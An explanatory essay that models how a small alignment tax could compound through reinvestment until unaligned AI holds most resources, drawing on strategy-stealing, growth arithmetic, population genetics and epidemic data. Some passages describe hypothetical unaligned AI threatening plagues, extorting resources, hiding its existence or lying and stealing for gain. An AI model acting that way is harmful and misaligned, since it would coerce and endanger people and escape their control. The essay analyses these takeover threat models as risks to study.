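# How small growth-rate gaps between aligned and unaligned AI compound into lost resource share

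## The worry that a small cost of alignment could lose most of the future

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue the aims of the people they work for. An unaligned AI pursues something else, whether or not anyone intended it to. Alignment may make a system less productive, because developers may have to use computing power to check its work, involve a human in decisions it could make faster alone, or rule out profitable methods. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. The efficiency penalty, τ, measures it as the fraction of output lost per unit of resources. With τ at 5%, an aligned system produces 95 units where an unaligned system with the same chips and electricity produces 100.

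A one-time loss of that size would matter little. The worry is that it would compound through reinvestment. Suppose some people have AI that serves their aims (the aligned side), and they share the world with AI systems that have other aims, along with anyone who backs those systems (the unaligned side). Both sides reinvest their output in growth. If the aligned side earns a slightly lower return each time, its share of all resources shrinks even as its holdings grow, and over enough time it could go from a large majority to a minority.

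Most discussion starts from a case that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), in which humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then go, in expectation, to things that humans like. That hope depends on the strategy-stealing assumption: for any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later how to use it, as they can with money and computers. This matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

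The strategy-stealing assumption is easy to believe for plain resource gathering, since an aligned AI can follow the same business plan as an unaligned AI and use the profits for different goals. Some strategies, however, depend on having allies who share one's values. A majority can copy a minority's methods in these cases, but the reverse is not always possible. The name comes from combinatorial game theory, where a strategy-stealing argument shows that the second player in certain symmetric games has no guaranteed win, because the first player could make a harmless move and then play the second player's strategy. In the AI case, the assumption requires only that an equally good plan exists, not that anyone literally copies one.

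### Taylor's symmetry argument

Christiano's reasoning for the 99% figure comes from a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* (2017). In a unit-sum game, each of *n* players chooses an action, and player *i* receives a share *sᵢ* of a fixed prize. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The shares may also depend on a fact *X* about the environment that the players do not know. The game is symmetric if swapping the players swaps their shares, so that an action yields the same share whoever takes it.

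Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for any whole number *k* above 1, can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize in expectation, whatever *X* turns out to be, provided it knows the other side's policy. To do this, the majority splits into *k* − 1 groups, each as large as the minority, and any players left over act as they please. Each group independently draws its actions from the same probability distribution that the minority uses. By symmetry, every group expects the same share as the minority, so the minority can expect at most 1/*k*. If *k* = 100, the humans form 99 groups, each the size of the single AI coalition, and can expect to keep at least 99% of the prize.

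The theorem guarantees a majority only its proportional share. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that this bound cannot be improved, because in some symmetric games a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players can get no more than half the prize. Taylor also raised a practical difficulty. The best way to gain resources depends on a player's situation, so the majority has to copy a rival's method for turning a situation into a plan. Taylor left open how anyone would infer that method from the rival's behaviour.

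Symmetry is the important condition for growth, and an efficiency penalty breaks it because the same action yields less for the aligned side. If the penalty applies once and leaves each of the 99 human groups with 5% less than the AI, the humans hold 94.05 units against the AI's 1, and their share falls from 99% to 98.95%. If it applies in every round of reinvestment, so that the aligned side ends each round with 5% less than an equally large rival would have, the humans become a minority in the ninetieth round.

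*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates the same point with an investor who has $100 and accidentally gives $50 to a competing firm. The investor then doubles the remaining money every year, while the firm triples its own. After ten years the investor has about $51,000 but holds under 2% of the combined wealth. Taylor's argument rules out this loss of share only when both sides can grow at the same rate, so any lasting penalty on growth, however small, removes the guarantee.

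### How far the assumption holds

Christiano's essay lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and he considers a failure of alignment the most important. If every smart AI turned out to want paperclips, building one would serve people who want paperclips but would be useless to everyone else.

Several of the other failures would remain even if people could build aligned AI. Humans are fragile, so an AI that does not need them can threaten a plague or damage the ecosystems they live on. A group with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half, and those who hold the other 99% cannot copy that threat. AI systems with simple, explicit values might merge into one very efficient coalition while humans fail to form 99 coalitions to match it. People may also have scruples about how they acquire resources, and they spend some of what they have on the present.

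Only some items on this list describe a growth gap. Scruples and poor coordination could create one by lowering the aligned side's returns year after year. A successful threat would shift resource shares all at once, so calculations about compounding won't predict it.

Christiano concluded that the assumption is not really true but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying its possible failures as exceptions. He added that a human majority could do more than imitate a minority, since it could also stop the minority from doing harm.

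Critics have read the same list and concluded instead that the assumption is more or less false and a poor place to start. Humans quarrel among themselves and observe laws and taboos that an unaligned AI can ignore. If an AI had hidden its existence, the majority would not know it had an opponent. Critics also argue that a system that defers to its user takes on the user's mistakes, and that a user who cannot follow a subtle strategy cannot sensibly approve it. The deference that makes the system safe would then slow its growth for as long as it operates. Defenders can answer that the user need not approve each step and could give an instruction as broad as "acquire resources and keep me in control of them". That would narrow the gap, but the user would have to trust an AI whose methods they may be unable to check.

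The two camps disagree partly about the time horizon, which determines whether the assumption is "good enough". An approximation that is off by 1% a year is excellent over a decade, in which a 99% share falls to about 98.9%. Over some 460 years, the same error turns that majority into a minority.

### Where the penalty comes from

One reason aligned AI may be less competitive is that it may be hard to direct an AI toward a chosen goal. Current methods might be bad at directing AI toward any goal, or good outcomes might be harder to measure than, say, clicks. Technical alignment research tries to reduce this disadvantage, and complete success would eliminate it.

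Good values can themselves put an AI at a competitive disadvantage. An AI that perfectly serves decent people will refuse to lie or steal for them, and it will spend some resources protecting frail human bodies. It may reject the most productive form of organisation if that form involves suffering or tyranny, and it may pause to reflect while a rival moves ahead. Better engineering cannot remove these disadvantages, because the AI's owners want it to accept them. Their size depends on the rival, however. An unaligned AI with its own prohibitions, or with vulnerable dependants to protect, would face similar disadvantages.

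Races that leave everyone worse off are a separate problem, though writers on the future of competition often conflate the two. In an arms race, both parties would prefer smaller arsenals, so an enforceable agreement would help both. An unaligned side that gains share because its competitor has scruples has no such reason to sign one. The contrast is clearest in space, where an AI that wants paperclips would gladly agree that nobody should burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, because it could turn that galaxy into paperclips. An agent that values expansion for its own sake would refuse, because the agreement would offer it nothing it wants.

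### The older worry about selection

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) described the problem well before the term "alignment tax" was in use. Bostrom imagined a society of uploads, which are minds run as software from detailed brain scans. Uploads can copy themselves at will, so their population might double in days. Some of them, whom Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents, keep up activities they value for their own sake, such as friendship, art and play. Others maximise fitness. They either hand over every mental function that a specialised module can perform more efficiently, possibly losing consciousness as a result, or stay conscious and do nothing but work. The eudaemonic agents get less done than the fitness-maximisers and lose ground to them over time.

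The eudaemonic agents may lose ground by running out of resources and dying, or by living on indefinitely, even in undiminished numbers, while controlling an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth. The second outcome is a declining share in the same sense as Christiano's 99%. Bostrom counted it as a disaster too, because the fitness-maximisers would consume matter and energy that the others could have put to better use. But he also concedes that robots that own property and feel nothing might be beneficial on balance, even if they reduce the eudaemonic share, provided they add enough to the total resources available.

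Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that the market would protect eudaemonic agents, even if each divided its income sensibly between enjoyment and investment. Powerful competitors might rob them or manipulate the law. Their values might drift over the generations. And if the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good, each agent will leave others to pay for it. Strict property rights would protect only what the eudaemonic agents already owned, and faster competitors would reach unclaimed territory first.

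Bostrom's remedy was a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could tax the fitness-maximisers and subsidise the rest. A smaller power that tried this alone would fall behind neighbours that did not, and selection would then act among the powers themselves. Bostrom was making a conditional argument, not a prediction, to challenge the belief that evolution can be trusted to improve things.

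### Copying now and spending later

Bostrom's eudaemonic agents lose because they spend resources on what they value while they are still competing. A far-sighted agent could instead compete exactly as a fitness-maximiser does, build up its resources, and turn to art and friendship once no rival could exploit the change. If every agent did this, competition would stop selecting among values, because agents with very different values would behave alike while they competed.

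Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, expected altruistic values to gain influence over time because selection favours whoever cares most about the distant future, and one can care about it for unselfish reasons. Animals do not show this pattern because they do not plan backwards from distant goals and their offspring are imperfect copies, but these limits might not apply to machines.

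In space settlement, waiting until the end of the journey to create flourishing societies could sacrifice very little speed. A self-replicating probe must already carry a vast store of data for navigation and manufacturing, so adding an instruction to create those societies on arrival might slow it by only one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, it would trail a rival without the instruction by a hundredth of a light-year, which is trivial compared with the random spacing of the stars. This result depends on the expansion of the universe, which puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach. If there were unlimited room to expand, the same slowdown would eventually leave the rival with nearly all the resources.

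A weakness of the argument is that an agent that waits must make sure its later selves and successors still want what it wants. Rivals that welcome any powerful successor do not need to do this and can redesign themselves more freely. Bostrom thought that error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfectly reliable, but doubted that anyone could foresee how minds would change as they learn and gain new abilities. Competition might therefore keep favouring agents that care less about preserving their values.

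Some values also cannot be postponed. A person can put off a holiday until the contest is over, but not honesty or keeping children alive. Waiting therefore reduces the disadvantage of having scruples much less than that of pursuing enjoyment, so alignment probably still slows growth somewhat.

Whether that remainder matters depends on the size of the growth gap *s*, the unaligned side's growth rate minus the aligned side's, in percentage points per year. We therefore need to know how large *s* is if alignment costs a given fraction of output, and whether that penalty slows growth permanently or lowers output once and leaves both sides growing at the same pace. We also need to know how long growth can continue before resources run out. The loss might stop before the aligned side's share falls below half if research shrinks the penalty, the aligned side can copy the faster side's methods or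 owns some of its businesses, or the gap changes as the shares change.

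## How shares move when one side grows slightly faster

The simplest model of a growth gap has two stocks of resources, each growing at its own constant rate. Let *A* be the aligned side's resources and *U* the unaligned side's, with growth rates *a* and *u*. After *t* years the two stocks are

*A* = *A*₀ e^(*at*) and *U* = *U*₀ e^(*ut*),

where *A*₀ and *U*₀ are the amounts at the start. If the rates are equal, neither side gains on the other. An American economy eight times the size of the British one stays eight times as large if both grow at the same exponential rate, to take an example from Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

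If *u* exceeds *a*, the growth gap is *s* = *u* − *a*. Dividing one stock by the other gives the odds, *R*:

*R* = *A*/*U* = *R*₀ e^(−*st*)

With continuous compounding, how fast the slower side loses ground depends only on the gap between the two growth rates. A side growing at 3% a year against a rival's 4% loses ground as fast as one growing at 39% against 40%. With a gap of 1 percentage point, the odds *R* (the slower side's resources divided by the faster side's) fall by about 1% a year and halve every 69 years. The logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line, ln *R* = ln *R*₀ − *st*, where *R*₀ is the starting odds, *s* is the gap and *t* is time in years.

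The share follows from the odds, since *x* = *R*/(1 + *R*). To find how fast it moves, multiply the rate at which *x* changes with *R*, which is 1/(1 + *R*)², by the rate at which *R* changes with time, which is −*sR*. Because *R*/(1 + *R*) is *x* and 1/(1 + *R*) is 1 − *x*, the result is

d*x*/d*t* = −*s* *x*(1 − *x*).

The product *x*(1 − *x*) is close to zero when either side holds nearly all the resources and largest when the two sides hold equal shares. The share therefore falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Biologists use the same equation for two types of organism and call *s* the selection coefficient.

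Economists have found similar curves in markets. In *A simple substitution model of technological change*, Fisher and Pry (1971) assumed that once a new technology has taken a few percent of a market from an old one, it will take the rest along a logistic curve. They reported that this model fit a wide variety of cases very well. But other contests may not follow the same pattern. Metcalfe (2005) argued that competition produces a logistic curve only in special cases. One such case is two competitors with a constant gap between their growth rates.

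### How long a given loss takes

Rearranging the straight line gives the time the aligned side takes to fall from one share to another:

*t* = [ln(odds at start) − ln(odds at end)] / *s*

If the aligned side starts with a 99% share, its odds are 99, with a logarithm of 4.595. At 90% the odds are 9 and the logarithm is 2.197. Dividing the difference of 2.398 by a growth-rate gap of 0.01 per year gives about 240 years for the share to fall from 99% to 90%. The aligned side loses its majority after about 460 years, when the odds reach 1 and their logarithm is zero. Its share falls to 10% after about 680 years, when the odds are one-ninth and the logarithm is −2.197. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger gap.

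| Growth gap | Years from 99% to 90% | Years from 99% to 50% | Years from 99% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 point a year | 2,400 | 4,600 | 6,800 |
| 1 point a year | 240 | 460 | 680 |
| 5 points a year | 48 | 92 | 136 |

The table uses continuously compounded growth rates. Published rates usually compare one year's total with the previous year's, and the difference between the two measures is larger when growth is fast. If one economy grows by 5% from year to year and another by 4%, the continuous gap is 0.96 points and the slower economy's majority lasts 480 years. If one grows by 100% and the other by 95%, the continuous gap is only 2.5 points, so the majority lasts about 180 years instead of the 92 the table gives for a 5-point gap. By the same conversion, a side that ends each round 5% behind an equal rival has a continuous gap of 5.13 points per round.

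The aligned side's share falls slowly at first. With a growth gap of 1 point, an aligned side that starts at 99% loses about a hundredth of a percentage point in the first year and takes 70 years to lose its first full point. Near 50%, it loses a point every four years. Yet the odds fall at the same proportional rate throughout, and by the time the share reaches 90%, more than half of the time to parity has passed. The loss is easier to detect early by tracking the logarithm of the odds or the unaligned side's share, which grows tenfold as the aligned side's share falls from 99% to 90%.

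If the growth gap lasts, a large head start does little to make up for it, because the starting share enters the formula only through a logarithm. If the unaligned side began with 0.1% of resources instead of 1%, the aligned majority would last about 690 years instead of 460. Each further tenfold cut in the rival's starting share would add another 230 years, while cutting the growth gap from 1 percentage point to 0.1 would add more than 4,000. Halving the gap extends the majority by as much as squaring the starting odds, so a side with 99% of resources would gain as much time from halving its growth disadvantage as from raising its share to 99.99%.

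### When share matters and when wealth is enough

The aligned side can grow richer even as its share falls. Suppose it grows at 3% a year and the unaligned side at 4%, and that growth could continue for centuries. When the aligned side loses its majority after 460 years, it is almost a million times richer than at the start. Its share then approaches zero while its wealth keeps growing without limit.

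For many purposes, only a side's absolute wealth matters, not its share. People who want medicine, housing or scientific research can have more of each as their own resources grow, whatever a richer neighbour does, provided their property is secure and the supply of these things can grow too. The supply of land on Earth can't grow. If both sides bid for it, its price rises with their combined wealth, and the amount each can buy depends on its share of that wealth.

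Resources that nobody yet owns raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Forethought's essay considers what would happen if countries divided the rest of the solar system's resources in proportion to their economic output. This would leave their shares unchanged but could make a temporary lead permanent. Other countries could eventually catch up with the leader's technology once it stopped improving, but they would not get the resources the leader had already claimed.

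The aligned side's share would then depend heavily on the date of such a division. With a gap of 1 point and a 99% start, it would receive 98.4% of the new resources if the division came after 50 years, but only 40% if it came after 500. These figures assume proportional division, which may not hold. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources, in which case even a narrow majority at the right moment would secure far more than a proportional share.

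Security also depends on relative resources. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States can use arms to deter attack or take territory, but arms also affect how they settle other disputes. A side that can afford fewer arms than its rival may therefore have to concede more even if nobody fights.

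Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, modeled the bargaining in more detail. Two states take turns proposing a division of territory, and each can accept the other's offer, reject it or attack. An attacker wins everything with a probability that reflects the balance of power, and both sides pay the costs of war. As one state becomes stronger, it demands more. If each knows how willing the other is to fight, they always reach a settlement. If they are uncertain, the probability of war is zero when the division of benefits roughly matches the balance of power, and generally rises as the mismatch grows.

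This suggests that a growth gap could lead to war well before the aligned side becomes a minority. Suppose the unaligned side holds 1% of what is in dispute, its chance of winning a war equals its share of all resources, and a war would cost it a tenth of the value of everything in dispute. It would expect to gain from fighting once its share of resources passed 11%. With a growth gap of 1 point, it would pass that share after 250 years, two centuries before it reached half. These numbers are only illustrative, since wealth translates imperfectly into military strength. Powell also held the balance of power fixed during the bargaining and left shifts caused by uneven economic growth to future work.

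Scholars of international relations have long debated whether states care about their own gains or about gains relative to others. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) attributed the difference to the constraints states face rather than to their preferences. On this view, people who care only about their own prosperity can still have reason to watch their share if a rival could use its wealth against them. They could safely ignore their share if the rival couldn't do this and nothing scarce remained to be divided.

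### More than two competitors

The aligned and unaligned sides would each probably contain many groups, growing at different rates. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, derived the general rule for any number of self-replicating types. If type *i* grows at rate *fᵢ* and makes up a fraction *pᵢ* of the total, then

d*pᵢ*/d*t* = (*fᵢ* − *f̄*) *pᵢ*,

where *f̄* is the average growth rate, weighted by share. This is the replicator equation. A group gains share when it grows faster than the average and loses share when it grows more slowly. With two groups, the aligned side's rate falls short of the average by *s*(1 − *x*), which gives back the earlier equation.

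The average growth rate rises over time because faster groups make up more and more of the total. If each group's rate is constant, the average rises at a speed equal to the variance of the growth rates. The statistician Ronald Fisher stated a version of this result in 1930 and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. For two sides with shares *x* and 1 − *x* and growth rates that differ by *s*, the variance is *s*²*x*(1 − *x*). If the aligned side grows at 3% a year and the unaligned side at 4%, total growth is 3.01% when the aligned side has 99% of the total, 3.1% when it has 90% and 3.5% when it has half. The aligned side falls further below the average as its share shrinks, even though its own growth stays at 3%.

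A group whose share is rising can still lose ground later. If three groups grow at 2%, 3% and 4% a year and start with 60%, 39% and 1% of resources, average growth is initially 2.41%, so the middle group's share rises. It becomes a majority after 47 years and peaks at 72% after about 205 years. By then the fastest group has pushed average growth up to 3%, so the middle group's share begins to fall, and it loses its majority in year 362. *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018), a set of lecture notes, states that when there are two types, the fitter one dominates in the long run provided it was present at the start.

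The aligned side can keep its majority for longer if its members grow at different rates. Suppose it starts with 99% of all resources, and the unaligned side grows at 4% a year. If all of the aligned side's resources grew at 3.45%, it would keep its majority for about 840 years. If half grew at 3% and half at 3.9%, the initial average would be the same, but the majority would last about 3,900 years because the faster-growing members would soon hold nearly all of the aligned side's resources. But those members may be the ones who gave up the most to compete, in which case the aligned side would preserve its share partly by changing what it values, as Bostrom feared.

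Fisher's result depends on the growth rates staying constant. Baez showed that when they change, the average growth rate moves by the variance plus the average change in the rates themselves. If crowding slows everyone down, total growth can fall while the fastest group continues to gain share. When growth rates depend on which other groups are present, shares can move in a permanent cycle. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) describes such cycles, in which average fitness rises and falls but has no long-run trend.

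### Britain and the United States since 1870

Real economies show how much a small gap in growth rates can matter over a century or more. Broadberry and Fukao, in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World*, give output per head in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for inflation and for price differences between countries. Between 1870 and 2010, output per head rose from $3,190 to $23,777 in the United Kingdom (1.43% a year) and from $2,445 to $30,491 in the United States (1.80% a year). With that gap of 0.37 percentage points, British output per head went from 30% above the American level to 22% below it, even though it grew more than sevenfold.

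The exact numbers are uncertain, and Broadberry and Fukao advise readers to treat them as broad trends. In the newer Maddison figures, which Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) reproduces, the two countries were level in about 1880, rather than in the early twentieth century as in the older estimates.

Output per head also leaves out population, which affects each side's share of total resources. According to the OECD's *The World Economy*, total output between 1820 and 2001 grew 679-fold in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand combined, and 47-fold in Western Europe. The ratio of their outputs therefore changed by a factor of 14, a gap of about 1.5 points a year. The two regions had almost the same output per head in 1820, and by 2001 the four countries produced only 1.4 times as much per head, so most of the shift came from faster population growth. A side can thus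 lose share to a rival that is barely more productive if the rival expands faster.

The gap between British and American growth rates did not hold steady either. From 1870 to 1950, American output per head grew faster by an average of 0.73 percentage points a year. The gap was close to zero from then until 1973, and afterwards British output per head grew slightly faster than American. Extending the 1870–1950 trend would have put Britain at 47% of the American level by 2010, but the actual figure was 78%.

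## What population genetics says about small advantages and chance

Biologists worked out the arithmetic of small growth advantages in the 1920s. They have since measured these advantages in bacteria and viruses, which multiply fast enough for people to watch one type replace another. They also studied the role of chance, which the smooth curves above leave out.

### The selection coefficient

The geneticist Haldane (1924), in *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection*, wanted to know whether natural selection works fast enough to explain the evolution that biologists observe. He compared two types of organism and defined a coefficient of selection, *k*, as the fraction by which the weaker type falls behind in one generation. If *k* is 0.01, then 99 of the weaker type survive to breed for every 100 of the stronger, starting from equal numbers. Each generation therefore multiplies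 the weaker type's odds by 1 − *k*, and after *n* generations

*Rₙ* = *R*₀(1 − *k*)ⁿ, so ln *Rₙ* ≈ ln *R*₀ − *kn* when *k* is small.

This is the same straight line as in the two-sided growth model, with generations in place of years. If an aligned side ends each round of reinvestment 5% behind a rival that started the round with equal resources, the selection coefficient against it is 0.05. Biologists now usually write *s* for the coefficient and measure it as the slope of the log-odds, as Fink and Manhart (2026) recommend in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*.

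Haldane calculated that a type with an advantage of one in a thousand needs 9,184 generations to rise from 1% to 99% of a population if it does not interbreed with its competitor. If the two types interbreed and differ in a single dominant gene, the rise takes 16,582 generations, because selection barely affects a recessive gene while it is rare. The first figure is the better guide to competing stocks of resources, which do not interbreed.

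The same reasoning can estimate the size of an advantage from how quickly a trait spread. A dark form of the peppered moth appeared in Manchester in 1848 and had replaced the pale form there before 1901. Haldane assumed that dark moths made up at most 1% of the population in 1848 and at least 99% fifty generations later. For the dark form to spread that quickly, its survival rate must have been at least 1.5 times that of the pale form.

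Haldane's equations assume nothing about the size of the whole population. He pointed out that a type may spread because it is better at taking food or mates from other members of its species, and the population may then shrink as the fitter type takes over. An unaligned side could similarly gain share by methods that leave less for everyone, so the aligned side would lose wealth as well as share.

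### One virus variant replaces another

In late 2020 a new variant of SARS-CoV-2, later named Alpha, spread through England. Davies, Abbott and colleagues estimated its advantage in *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7* (2021). They fitted regression models to changes over time in each variant's share, by region, of more than 150,000 virus samples sequenced by UK laboratories. Alpha's growth rate exceeded that of the previously dominant variant by 0.104 a day (95% confidence interval 0.100 to 0.108). Assuming 5.5 days between one infection and the next, each person with Alpha infected 77% more people than someone with the earlier variant did.

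With a gap of that size, the odds double about every 6.7 days, and a variant takes 44 days to go from 1% of cases to half. The observed rise was similar. Alpha went from near zero to over 50% in under two months, according to Mishra, Mindermann and colleagues (2021), in *Changing composition of SARS-CoV-2 lineages and rise of Delta variant in England*, and Alpha caused about 95% of new infections by 29 March 2021.

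The Alpha variant's share of infections rose even when restrictions were reducing infections overall. Vöhringer, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Genomic reconstruction of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*, analysed 281,178 viral genomes from 315 local authorities. In 246 of those areas, Alpha cases grew during the November 2020 lockdown while cases of other variants fell. The fall in total cases hid the growth of the variant that would cause the next wave.

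Delta, which first appeared in English surveillance samples in March 2021, then replaced Alpha. The ratio of Delta to Alpha rose by about 59% every 5.1 days, a growth-rate gap of 0.091 a day. With that gap, a variant takes about three months to rise from 1% to 98%, and Delta made up 98% of the genomes sampled on 26 June.

Even with this much data, researchers disagreed about the size of the gap. Davies and colleagues estimated Alpha's advantage in infections per case at 43% to 83%, depending on the model. *The use of representative community samples to assess SARS-CoV-2 lineage competition* reports that Alpha's growth rate in early 2021 was only 0.049 a day higher than that of all other variants combined. Halving the estimated gap doubles the predicted time to any given share, so a forecast of when a side will lose its majority can be badly wrong even when the direction of change is obvious.

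A rising share does not always indicate faster growth. In the spring of 2021, several coronavirus variants with a mutation that helps the virus evade antibodies gained ground in England. Travellers kept bringing them in, and after accounting for this, Vöhringer and colleagues found that the variants probably spread no faster than Alpha. In an economy, gifts, outside investment or conquest could likewise raise the share of a side with no growth advantage.

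### Small advantages in Lenski's bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski began a much longer experiment in 1988, with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* (Wiser and Lenski, 2015) describes the procedure. Every day, researchers transfer a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask of sugar solution, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the food runs out. This takes about 6.64 doublings, or generations. The researchers periodically freeze samples so they can later revive old strains and compete them against new ones.

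To measure relative fitness, the researchers put two strains in the same flask for a day. One strain carries a harmless genetic marker that changes the colour of its colonies, so the researchers can count each strain at the start and the end. Relative fitness is one strain's number of doublings divided by the other's. If one strain multiplies 126-fold and the other 100-fold, the faster strain's relative fitness is 1.05. In the terms used for the two sides, the slower strain has a relative gap δ of just under 5%.

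Stanek, Cooper and Lenski (2009), in *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment*, identified a mutation in one of the experiment's twelve bacterial populations. They inserted it into the original strain and measured a relative fitness of 1.05, a 5% advantage. A flask holds several hundred million bacteria. If the advantage stayed at 5%, the descendants of a single mutant would make up half of them in fewer than 600 generations, or about three months.

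The researchers then looked for the mutation in frozen samples. None of 51 bacteria from generation 500 had it, but 14 of 31 from generation 1,000 did, and 29 of 30 from generation 1,500. A constant 5% advantage would have raised the mutation's share from 45% to 97% in about 100 generations, and nearly every bacterium would have had it by generation 1,500. The measured shares imply an average advantage nearer 1% between generations 1,000 and 1,500, though the samples are small enough that this is only a rough estimate.

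Competition from other improved strains explains the difference. Stanek and colleagues took five bacteria with the mutation and five without it from generation 1,000 and competed them in pairs. The carriers' average advantage was only 0.75%, because the others had acquired useful mutations of their own. A test against the original strain had therefore overstated the mutation's advantage over its actual rivals. An unaligned AI's advantage over today's aligned systems could shrink in the same way if aligned systems improve in other respects.

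The advantage also depended on the food. In glucosamine, a different sugar, the same mutation made the bacteria 5% less fit than the original strain. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) reports that the advantages of several early mutations in the experiment also vary with how common the mutants are. A growth gap measured in one market, or at one split of resources between aligned and unaligned AI, may therefore be a poor guide to the gap under other conditions.

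*The stagnation paradox* points out that high relative fitness does not guarantee high output. When researchers grew the populations separately, the evolved ones produced fewer cells than the original strain, partly because each cell was larger. Comparing only the final cell counts would have wrongly suggested that the original strain was fitter.

### How luck affects a rare type

A type with an advantage can still die out while it is rare. Haldane calculated the risk in 1927, using a method that Ronald Fisher had introduced five years earlier. Suppose a mutant in a large population leaves 1 + *s* offspring on average, where ordinary members leave one, and that the actual number varies at random. Let *y* be the probability that its line of descendants survives for good. The line dies out only if every offspring's line does. If offspring numbers follow the Poisson distribution, the standard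 pattern for many independent chances of a rare event, this means that

1 − *y* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*y*).

Taking logarithms gives (1 + *s*)*y* = *y* + *y*²/2 + …, where the remaining terms are tiny if *y* is small. Cancelling *y* leaves *sy* ≈ *y*²/2, so *y* ≈ 2*s*. A mutant with a 1% advantage therefore has only about a 2% chance of founding a lasting line. Even a mutant that leaves twice as many offspring as its rivals dies out about 20% of the time.

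Computer simulations support the 2*s* formula for small advantages. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* describes a test that placed a single mutant in a population of 250,000 and ran 200,000 times for each value of *s*. The mutant's survival rate was close to 2*s* when *s* was small and fell below 2*s* as *s* grew. Greater variation in the number of offspring also lowers the chance of survival. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the general result as 2*s* divided by the variance in offspring number, so quadrupling the variance cuts a 2% chance to 0.5%.

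Chance extinction protects a majority against a rare competitor only if the competitor seldom appears. With a 1% advantage, 35 mutants have a better than even chance of founding at least one lasting line, whether they arise together or one at a time. If developers keep producing unaligned systems with a small growth advantage, early failures will not keep such systems out for long.

Once a type is established, luck still moves its share. Biologists call this random drift: some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others, so shares wander even when no type has an advantage. In 1962 Motoo Kimura derived a formula for the probability that a type eventually takes over the whole population. For organisms with one copy of each gene, *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* gives it as

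*P* = (1 − e^(−2*Nsp*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*)),

where *N* is the population size, *s* the advantage and *p* the type's starting share. The table applies the formula to a faster type that starts with 1% of the population and has a 1% advantage.

| Population (*N*) | Faster type at the start | *N* × *s* | Chance that it takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 86% |
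| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | nearly 100% |

With no advantage, the chance of taking over would be 1% in every row, the same as the starting share. Selection outweighs drift only when *N* times *s* is well above one. For a single mutant with a very small advantage, the formula reduces to about 1/*N*, the chance of taking over by luck alone, plus *s*. The two terms are equal when *Ns* = 1. A rare type can still die out when *Ns* is large. In the second row *Ns* is 10, but the faster type usually dies out because it starts with only ten members.

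For two sides competing over resources, the nearest equivalent of *N* is the number of holdings that gain or lose value independently. An unaligned side that held 1% of the world's resources in thousands of separate businesses would be unlikely to die out by chance, but one that put everything into a single project could lose it all at once. A thousand copies of the same AI may count as only a few independent competitors if they all make the same mistake at the same time.

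### When a whole side has good and bad years

Drift becomes negligible in a large population because individual luck averages out. A shock that hits everyone on one side, such as a new law or a flaw in a widely used model, does not average out, however large that side is. When such shocks occur, a growth gap becomes visible only over time.

Suppose the difference between the two sides' growth rates averages *s* but varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, and that each year's variation is independent of the last. After *t* years, the average change in the log-odds is *st*. The variances of the yearly shocks add up, so their combined standard deviation is σ√*t*. The accumulated gap catches up with one standard deviation when *st* = σ√*t*, which gives

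*t* = (σ/*s*)².

If σ is 10% and *s* is 1%, the accumulated gap takes 100 years to reach one standard deviation. If the yearly shocks follow a normal distribution, the slower side then still has about a 16% chance of holding a larger share than it started with. The gap reaches two standard deviations after 400 years, when that chance is about 2%. Halving *s* quadruples both times, and halving σ cuts them to a quarter.

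Volatility of this size also makes it harder to predict when the aligned side will lose its majority. If that side starts with 99% of resources and its growth rate is 1 percentage point lower, it still has an even chance of being a minority after 460 years. But it has an 18% chance of being a minority in year 300, and an 18% chance of still holding a majority in year 700. People might therefore see no clear trend for generations while the aligned side was losing decisively, or mistake a run of bad years for a lasting disadvantage.

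The rule depends on shocks being independent. If good years tend to follow bad ones, the shocks partly cancel and the gap shows sooner. If one side's luck persists for decades, as it might after a major invention, the gap takes longer to show.

### Volatility drag and the reckless competitor

Volatility also lowers compound growth. A fund that gains 20% one year and loses 20% the next has 96% of its original money, although its average return is zero. The reason is that a loss reduces the base on which later gains build. In logarithms, a return of *r* adds ln(1 + *r*), or roughly *r* − *r*²/2, so a side with an average return of μ and a standard deviation of σ grows at a typical rate of about

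μ − σ²/2.

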